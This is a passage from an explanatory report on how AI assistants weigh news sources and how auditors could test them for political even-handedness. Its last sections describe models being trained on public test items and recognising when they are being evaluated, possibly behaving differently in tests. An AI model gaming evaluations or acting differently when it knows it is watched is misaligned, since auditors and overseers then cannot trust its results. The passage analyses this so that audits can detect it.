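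Lateral reading can also lead an assistant to adopt someone's rating inadvertently, because a search for a controversial outlet may well return its MBFC profile, its Wikipedia page and attacks by its political opponents. Instead of repeating their verdicts, the assistant should look for facts it can check, such as who owns the outlet or which story it retracted.

NPR and NewsGuard's test of chatbots on foreign propaganda, published in August 2026, gives some idea of how well assistants check claims. The researchers chose 15 false narratives and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. NPR checked whether each answer began by rejecting the claim or the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer had to do all three to count as a debunk,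 and about three-quarters did.

That result is encouraging, but the test included no true stories, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The test also used NewsGuard's fact checks as the answer key, though these concerned particular claims and didn't use its outlet scores. The chatbots chose their own methods, so the test doesn't show how much tracing a claim to its origin helped.

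An assistant can misjudge a story if it gets the origin wrong. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread. A high credibility score for Le Point would have made the mistake worse by making the fake more believable. Searching the magazine's own site would probably have exposed it.

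An assistant must also check its own citations. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. A developer could automate this second look, and Einarsson and colleagues suggest a separate model could check every cited page. Both would make each answer slower and more expensive.

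Developers could train the assistant by rewarding it for finding the original document and describing it correctly. The training examples should include true claims from weak outlets and false claims from strong ones, so that the model can't succeed by relying on the outlet's name. The training method that reduced models' sensitivity to repeated text could also help the assistant avoid giving a claim extra weight because other outlets copied it.

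Claim-first checking doesn't work when there is no evidence to check the claim against. If a newspaper quotes two anonymous officials about a private meeting, the reader has only the newspaper's word for it. The same is true in the first hours after an attack, before anyone has examined the wreckage. An assistant should then say that the claim is unconfirmed and explain how the outlet's record bears on whether to believe it.

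### Combining judgments from people who disagree

People with different politics can also judge sources together. A developer could recruit mixed panels like those at AllSides and Ad Fontes, ideally without showing panelists the outlets' names. X's Community Notes shows that a rule requiring support from people who usually disagree can work at a large scale.

How the developer combines the scores matters as much as who gives them. Here are two invented outlets:

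| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Outlet B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The outlets are equal by average score, but A looks much worse by the lower score. Using the lower score stops one side from imposing an outlet that the other distrusts, but it also lets either side veto an accurate outlet by scoring it very low. No formula can fix this, because agreement is not the same as accuracy. A rule that requires agreement will hide a true finding about vaccines or crime if one party's supporters reject it.

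Averaging the answers one model gives in different political roles can't replace a panel of real people. But panels cost money, so a developer would probably use them only for a few hundred important outlets and for cases where the assistant's other checks give conflicting results.

Alternatively, users could choose the standard. Before searching, a user might ask for official documents only, exclude opinion pieces or require at least two independent reports. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users limit which domains or kinds of source a search can use, but they haven't tested whether this helps. It could also fit the federal rules on AI, since the 2025 executive order allows partisan judgments that a user asks for.

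Many people may choose sources they already agree with. A setting such as "conservative outlets only" could leave someone unaware of a court ruling that those outlets had ignored. The assistant could follow the user's setting when it selects commentary, but still report strong contrary evidence and say where it came from.

### What developers tell their models about sources

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all described how their models should treat sources, but none of the descriptions is a complete method.

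| Developer | Guidance on sources | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use reliable sources and emphasise positions with the strongest scientific support | Which sources are reliable |
| Anthropic | Be accurate and balanced, and point out disputed claims and sources with a particular viewpoint | How far to discount such a source |
| xAI, in July 2025 | Find sources that represent all sides, and assume that viewpoints from the media are biased | How to decide which side is right |

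OpenAI's guidance comes from its Model Spec, which the company quoted to NPR. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the principle "Seek the truth together", under which models shouldn't steer users in order to serve an agenda. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), models should express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI updated the document on August 18, 2026 to clarify what a model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

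Anthropic's guidance in the table comes from a spokesperson, who described Claude to NPR in response to the propaganda test. The stated goal of making disagreements and viewpoints visible is close to what a claim-first answer should contain, but stating it doesn't ensure that Claude meets it. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or Claude may have found little else on those stories.

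xAI, now SpaceXAI, gave the most specific instructions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* quotes the prompt for its chatbot Grok as asking for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on controversial questions. This is a good rule for finding out what people think about abortion. It works less well for the monastery strike, where the Russian and Ukrainian accounts can't both be true and an assistant has to examine the wreckage evidence.

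*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok was instructed to assume that the media are biased. This is reasonable as a warning about opinions, but because it applies to all media, it doesn't help to tell a careful newspaper from a careless one. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes tests in which xAI's prompt changes moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025. Because xAI changed several instructions at once, including one to be "politically incorrect", the tests can't show how much the instruction about media mattered.

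VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports on screenshots of an earlier Grok prompt that included a partisan source rule: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This rule excludes a source because of its conclusion, regardless of its evidence or record. xAI's later wording was better in this respect. According to Willison (2025), the company instructed Grok in July 2025 to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

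Developers can test whether models follow such rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI published for this purpose, and *SpecEval* (2025) sets out an automated way to audit models against their own developers' specifications. But a model could follow the rule "use reliable sources" and still have a partisan idea of which sources are reliable. The rule would be easier to test if it specified what counts as evidence that a source is reliable.

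### One claim, two outlets and two answers

Suppose a city stopped requiring cash bail for most minor offences at the start of 2025, so more people awaited trial at home. A user asks whether re-arrests have gone up since then. The left-leaning Progressive reports that they have fallen, and the right-leaning Sentinel reports that they have risen by 30%. The city, outlets and figures are invented.

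An assistant has licensed a rating scheme that gives the Progressive 85 out of 100 and the Sentinel 55. It drops every outlet below 60 and answers:

> Re-arrests have fallen since the city ended cash bail for most minor offences, according to the Progressive.

If the scores were reversed, the user would learn only that re-arrests had risen by 30%. In both cases, the answer leaves out the score that determined it.

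An assistant that checks the claim first finds that both articles cite the county court's annual report. It reads the report and answers:

> Re-arrests rose by 30%, but the share of released people who were re-arrested fell slightly. The county court reports 400 re-arrests among 2,000 people released before trial in 2024 (20%), and 520 among 2,900 in 2025 (18%). The Sentinel reports only the change in the number and the Progressive only the change in the share, so both are correct but incomplete. The figures don't show that ending cash bail caused either change. The people released under the new rules faced minor charges and may have been less likely to be re-arrested anyway, and those released late in 2025 had less time to be re-arrested before the court made its count. The Progressive's owner gave money to the campaign against cash bail, and the Sentinel's editorial board supported keeping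 it. Independent checks of their crime coverage since 2023 found two errors in 40 Progressive articles and two in 38 Sentinel articles. The court runs the release programme, so it has an interest in good results too, and nobody outside the court has audited its figures.

The second answer barely uses the outlets' track records, because the court's report settles what happened to the numbers. Those track records would matter much more if the Sentinel had relied on an unnamed police officer for a figure that nobody else could see. The assistant would have to say that the claim rested on the Sentinel's word, and that the paper's crime coverage had been about as accurate as the Progressive's.

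Most users won't want three paragraphs. The assistant could show the first and offer the rest on request, as long as the first includes the main finding and any serious doubt. Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers included a caution, but only in the sixth paragraph, after it had repeated the false story. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that caveats are better than nothing but do little good if readers have to scroll past the disinformation to reach them.

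A developer could train an assistant on thousands of cases like this one and have graders reward answers whose statements they can verify from the linked documents. The left-leaning outlet should be right in some cases, the right-leaning outlet in others, and both or neither in the rest. Otherwise the model could learn to guess from an outlet's politics which report is true. The graders also need to penalise false balance. If the court's report had shown that the Sentinel's figure was wrong, a good answer would say so in its first sentence.

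## How even-handedness could be defined and checked

An assistant can check claims carefully and still be stricter with one political side. To test for this, an auditor first has to define even-handedness, and the obvious definitions conflict whenever one side has more unreliable outlets. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of political bias, but those tests cover the text of answers, not how a model judges its sources.

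### Four definitions

| Definition | An assistant is even-handed if |
|---|---|
| Equal averages | left-leaning and right-leaning outlets get the same average credibility score |
| Equal treatment | the same article gets the same verdict from a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet with the same record |
| Calibration | outlets with the same score turn out to be equally reliable, whatever their lean |
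| Equal false alarms | it wrongly flags the same share of reliable outlets on each side |

The easiest definition of even-handedness to check is that sources on each political side get the same average credibility score. Critics who treat a gap between those averages as proof of bias are using this definition. It works only if both sides are equally reliable. If they aren't, a developer can equalise the averages only by overrating one side or underrating the other.

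The other three definitions protect different groups. Equal treatment protects outlets from losing credibility because of their politics. Calibration protects users by making a score of 70 mean the same thing for outlets on either political side. Equal false-alarm rates protect honest outlets that share a political side with unreliable ones.

### Two groups of 100 outlets

Suppose groups A and B have 100 outlets each, and 20 of A's and 40 of B's are unreliable. A rater flags the outlets it considers unreliable. In each group, it flags 75% of the unreliable outlets, and 80% of the outlets it flags are unreliable.

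| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outlets | 20 | 40 |
| Unreliable outlets flagged (75%) | 15 | 30 |
| All flags (the row above ÷ 0.80) | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| Reliable outlets wrongly flagged | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Reliable outlets in the group | 80 | 60 |
| Share of reliable outlets wrongly flagged | 4.7% | 12.5% |

The rater looks equally good in both groups on two measures, yet a reliable outlet in B is 2.7 times as likely to get a false flag. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this has to happen. She was writing about scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the same formula applies here:

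share wrongly flagged = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

Here p is the share of outlets that are unreliable, v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of unreliable outlets that the rater flags. Both groups have v = 0.80 and c = 0.75, so only p differs. The first factor, p ÷ (1 − p), is 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 for A and 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 for B, so B's false-alarm rate must be about 2.7 times A's.

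A rater can match A's results in any two columns of the next table, but not in all three:

| | Unreliable outlets caught | Flags that are right | Reliable outlets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75% | 80% | 4.7% |
| Group B, as above | 75% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Group B, with A's catch rate and false-alarm rate | 75% | 91% | 4.7% |
| Group B, with A's share of correct flags and false-alarm rate | 28% | 80% | 4.7% |

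Equal averages would be even worse. If the rater issued 18.75 flags in each group and 80% were correct, it would miss 25 of B's unreliable outlets but only five of A's.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for graded scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a score is calibrated, the two groups can't match on both the average score of their reliable outlets and the average score of their unreliable outlets, unless they have equal shares of unreliable outlets or the score predicts perfectly.

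Better evidence makes the conflict smaller. If the rater caught 95% of unreliable outlets and 95% of its flags were right, it would wrongly flag 1.3% of A's reliable outlets and 3.3% of B's. B's rate would still be 2.7 times A's, but the gap would fall from 7.8 percentage points to 2.1.

### What each side could fairly conclude

Supporters of B could fairly say that their reliable outlets get more false accusations, and ask why. A test that worked equally well on every outlet would have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate in both groups, as in the third row of the last table. This rater does worse on B's reliable outlets, perhaps because it applies a stricter standard to them, or because they share vocabulary with B's unreliable ones.

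Supporters of A could reply that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, so users have no reason to discount the flags on B. They could add that the rater misses more unreliable outlets in B, where 16% of unflagged outlets are unreliable (10 of 62.5), compared with 6% in A (5 of 81.25).

These statements are all true of the same rater, but none of them shows that an outlet's politics affects the rating. Showing that requires an experiment that changes only the outlet's politics.

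Equal treatment can also conflict with calibration when the evidence is thin. Suppose 20% of the outlets in group A and 40% of those in group B are unreliable. All an assistant knows about a new site, besides its group, is that it has a warning sign four times as common among unreliable outlets as among reliable ones. By Bayes' rule, the site has a 50% chance of being unreliable if it belongs to A and a 73% chance if it belongs to B. A calibrated assistant would therefore trust two sites with the same warning sign differently because they belong to different groups.

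For news, equal treatment should take priority in such cases, because an honest new outlet can't change what others on its side publish, and people dispute the group figures. This will make some scores slightly off, so an assistant with this little evidence should call the site's credibility unknown and look for more evidence. An audit could reasonably require equal treatment of outlets with matching records, report calibration and false-alarm rates for each side, and ignore differences in average scores.

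### Six tests

| Test | Bias it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and swapped labels | Verdicts that change with the outlet's name | Bias against a topic or writing style, which stays in the text |
| Matched errors | A harsher view of one side's mistakes | Errors that nobody has documented |
| Invented outlets with identical records | A penalty for an outlet's politics | Preferences for particular real outlets |
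| Unfamiliar and foreign outlets | Automatic distrust, or trust, of unknown sources | Wrong verdicts on outlets that nobody has checked |
| Later corrections, court findings and official data | Believing one side's false claims more readily | Claims that nothing ever settles |
| Repeated runs with error bars | Tilts too small or unstable to see in one run | Flaws present in every run, such as slanted questions |

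**Labels.** The auditor would show the assistant each article without a name, then under the names of a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet with similar error rates. Each time, the assistant would estimate the chance that the main claim is true. The result is

tilt = average change under left-leaning names − average change under right-leaning names

where each change is measured from the version without a name. If left-leaning names raise the estimate by six points and right-leaning names raise it by two, the tilt is four points to the left. Existing label swaps mostly lack this match between error rates.

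Schuster and colleagues read answer probabilities directly from each model instead of relying on its written replies. An outside auditor of a commercial assistant may not have that access, but could instead ask the assistant for a number or count its verdicts over many runs.

One test would use matched pairs of documented errors, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. For example, both outlets might have overstated a crime figure and corrected it two days later. A politically mixed panel would first confirm, without seeing the outlets' names, that the two errors were about equally serious. The assistant would then say how much each error should lower trust in the outlet that made it.

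No two real errors match perfectly, so the auditor should also repeat the test with the outlets' names swapped. If the assistant both times calls the error attributed to the left-leaning outlet a slip and the one attributed to the right-leaning outlet misinformation, differences between the errors can't explain the wording.

Schuster and colleagues created realistic newspaper names by removing the places from real American ones and keeping the most common patterns. They then filled the 59 resulting templates, such as "The Herald" with a gap for a place, with fictional towns. An auditor could give one of these invented newspapers a record, such as six errors in 200 articles and five corrections, and write versions that differ only in one sentence about which party it endorses.

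The auditor should phrase the record in several ways. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that models often judged an outlet's prestige differently when given its founding year instead of its age, although the two carry the same information. Some versions should also give the paper a much worse record, with perhaps 40 errors and no corrections. An assistant that ignores records altogether would treat both parties' papers equally, but it would also fail to rate a paper lower for the worse record.

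To test how an assistant handles unfamiliar and foreign outlets, an auditor should use a sample that mixes honest small newspapers with lookalike news sites that support different parties. For most of these, the assistant should first say that it doesn't know the outlet, then search for it. The auditor would count how often the assistant invents a description, confuses the outlet with another one, or rejects it only because the search found nothing.

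Checking how an assistant judges foreign outlets requires people who read the language and know the country's parties. A conservative German paper may have little in common with a Republican-leaning American one, so applying an American left-right scale to German papers could create a bias or hide one.

**Later facts.** The auditor would save the pages available on a day when outlets disagreed, let the assistant search only those, and ask how likely each claim was. Months later, a correction, a court finding or official data may settle some of the claims. The Brier score measures the error:

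Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the claim was true and 0.64 if it was false. The auditor would compare the penalties for claims from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The auditor would also check calibration by testing whether, for each side, about 80% of the claims rated 80% likely turned out to be true.

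The events must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce the result from its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives June 2026 as their knowledge cutoff, so the Kyiv monastery strike of June 15 would be a risky test case for those models.

An auditor should report corrections, court rulings and agency figures separately, because each has a different weakness. Judging outlets by corrections alone would make careful ones look worst. Courts rule on few news stories, and agencies revise their figures and sometimes have an interest in what they show.

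Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) warns that results may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals. In the Icelandic study, the web version's slight lean disappeared on a second run. Running 200 questions ten times gives 2,000 answers, but they aren't independent because answers to the same question resemble each other. The error bars should therefore be calculated by resampling questions, keeping all ten answers to each question together.

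Testing many topics also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 independent topics at the usual 5% significance level, an unbiased assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Schuster and colleagues corrected for this when they compared many kinds of source.

The opposite mistake is to run a small test, find no significant difference and declare the assistant even-handed. Suppose 80% of claims hold up on each side. With 100 claims per side, the difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a large bias could go undetected. An auditor should choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, perhaps three points, and pass the assistant only if the whole 95% confidence interval falls within that limit in either direction. With a three-point limit, that would take nearly 1,400 claims per side even if the measured difference were zero.

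### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's evaluation uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as healthcare policy from a Democratic and a Republican point of view. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and humour. A Claude model grades whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request.

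In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Small differences between these scores mean little. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them. Anthropic says these prompts can appreciably affect the results.

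Claude's even-handedness scores have since risen. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user, which have little to do with judging sources.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% for even-handedness in October. The site, which describes itself as machine-run, did not find how many prompt pairs were used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It also ran 36 mirrored prompt pairs, and a judge model from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is mildly reassuring,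 but even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

Scores this high don't show whether the failures favour one party. At 98.3%, about 23 of 1,350 pairs fail. If 18 of those favoured the same party, the imbalance would be very unlikely to be chance, but the score would be the same as if the failures were evenly split.

Results also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But if each grader passes 90% of pairs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and their chance-corrected agreement would be only about 0.56. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

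OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
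- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

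OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses had nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates the rate among political ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in a one-week sample touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, fewer than roughly 0.17% of its political responses would show signs of bias, which is still low. But OpenAI's estimate came from the same grader, so it would miss the same kinds of bias.

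Neither company's test would detect unfair source selection. An assistant could discard every article from conservative outlets and still write equally detailed essays for both parties. Anthropic's description doesn't mention web search, and OpenAI's places it "out of scope" because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. Excluding search is a reasonable way to isolate the model's writing, but it leaves out the stage where an outlet's credibility matters most.

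The omission matters because assistants rely on sources to answer questions such as where candidates stand. Anthropic found that people asked Claude for this kind of information, which they could use to decide how to vote, more often than they asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. Requests for such advice appeared in only about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations.

### Adapting paired prompts to sources

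A developer could keep the paired design and change what differs between the two prompts. In one prompt, a right-leaning paper reports that a Democratic mayor hid a $2 million overspend. In the other, a left-leaning paper reports the same about a Republican mayor. Both papers are invented and have identical track records. The assistant should look for the city's accounts in both cases and reach the same verdict.

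In two more versions, each paper would report on a mayor from its own side. The assistant may trust these reports more because they go against the paper's own interest, but the increase should be the same for both papers.

| What the existing tests compare | What a source test would compare |
|---|---|
| Depth and strength of evidence in two answers | Whether the assistant opened the original document and looked for independent reports |
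| Acknowledgement of opposing views | Warnings about each outlet's owner, record or viewpoint |
| Refusals | Sources that the assistant found but dropped |
| Answers to five political versions of a question | The reliability of the sources behind the five answers |

The last row would show whether an assistant finds weaker sources for users who sound conservative or for users who sound liberal. Some of the difference could come from the search engine, because a charged question produces different queries, so the auditor should repeat the test with the same saved pages for all five versions.

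The grader may have its own biases about sources, so software should replace the outlets' names with neutral codes before the grader reads the answers. Human graders with different politics should also grade a sample of the answers.

Paired prompts work badly when one side of a real dispute is wrong. A request for evidence that vaccines cause autism and a request for evidence that they don't should get very different answers. A grader looking for equally strong evidence in both would penalise an accurate model. Source tests avoid this problem by keeping the facts identical and changing only who reports them.

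### Who should run the audit and choose the answer key

University researchers or a non-profit would be a better choice to check an assistant's even-handedness than its developer, a rating company or a government agency, provided that the developer doesn't select them or approve what they publish. The developer can see the search logs and control the model, but it benefits from a good result. Rating companies know the outlets, but some sell ratings or a rival chatbot. A government agency could demand access, but it has political leaders and power over the developer. Several developers could pay into a common fund for the checks, so that the researchers' next contract depends less on a good result.

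The answer key matters even more than the auditor. Suppose the key was wrong about ten of the 30 outlets in group B that the rater seemed to have flagged correctly, and those ten are in fact reliable. Then only 20 of the 37.5 flags are right, or 53% instead of 80%, and the rater has wrongly flagged 17.5 of 70 reliable outlets, or 25%. The rater's flags are the same, but they now look seriously unfair to B. A key built from expert ratings would hide this if the experts had made the same ten mistakes.

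The key should therefore consist of claims and documents instead of outlet scores. One way to build it would be:

1. Critics of the ratings from the left and the right propose cases and agree on the rules before anyone runs the test.
2. Checkers with different politics decide each case from the documents, without seeing which outlet made the claim.
3. If the checkers split along party lines, the case goes into a separate disputed set.
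4. The auditor reports the results with and without the disputed cases.

The fourth step prevents either side from excluding a fact because it is inconvenient. If the assistant looks even-handed only when the disputed cases are left out, readers can see that and examine those cases themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, the company has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal complaints a developer hadn't considered. They would be independent oversight only if the groups also helped choose the cases and could publish their own conclusions.

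### What a developer should publish

Users and critics would need at least:

- the definition of even-handedness the developer chose, and the largest difference it accepts
- any outlet ratings, blocklists or licensing deals that affect which sources the assistant uses
- the model version, system prompt, search settings and dates of the test
- results for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, with error bars and the direction of failures
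- false-alarm rates and calibration for each group, even if they look bad
- examples of failed cases, with the pages the assistant read

Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions for its even-handedness evaluation, so anyone can repeat it, and it reports results with and without the system prompt. Reporting both would also be useful when testing how a model judges news sources, because a business that builds on the model may use its own instructions and get different behaviour.

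Publishing the list of blocked outlets could help propagandists see which of their sites still get through. The developer could instead publish the rules behind the list, let the auditor check the full list, and tell any outlet that asks whether it is on the list and why.

### Keeping the model from learning the test

Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. The model may then treat the Progressive and the Sentinel equally in familiar examples but still favour one side's outlets elsewhere. Training for even-handedness is good if it carries over to new cases, so the auditor has to test the model on cases the developer hasn't seen.

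The auditor could publish the method and a set of practice questions but keep the scored questions secret, then release them after the audit and write new ones for the next. Facts that emerge after a model is trained, such as new court rulings, are especially useful because the model can't have been trained on them. If a model scores 99% on the public questions and 85% on equally difficult secret ones, it has probably been trained to do well on the public questions.

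Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour. The transcripts come from a general audit of behaviour, so they don't show that Claude judges news sources differently during tests, but they are a good reason to check whether it does.

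An assistant can easily recognise a prompt with two invented newspapers and a neat table of errors as a test. The auditor should put some of the same cases into ordinary requests, such as a user asking for help with a school report, and compare the verdicts. The developer could also let the auditor examine a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, to see whether the assistant checks left-leaning and right-leaning sources equally carefully.

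An unhelpful model can pass every test of equal treatment by answering each question with "sources disagree", because it then has zero tilt and never wrongly flags anyone. The auditor should therefore also score accuracy on the same cases and fail any assistant that treats both sides alike but can't tell a careful report from an invented one.
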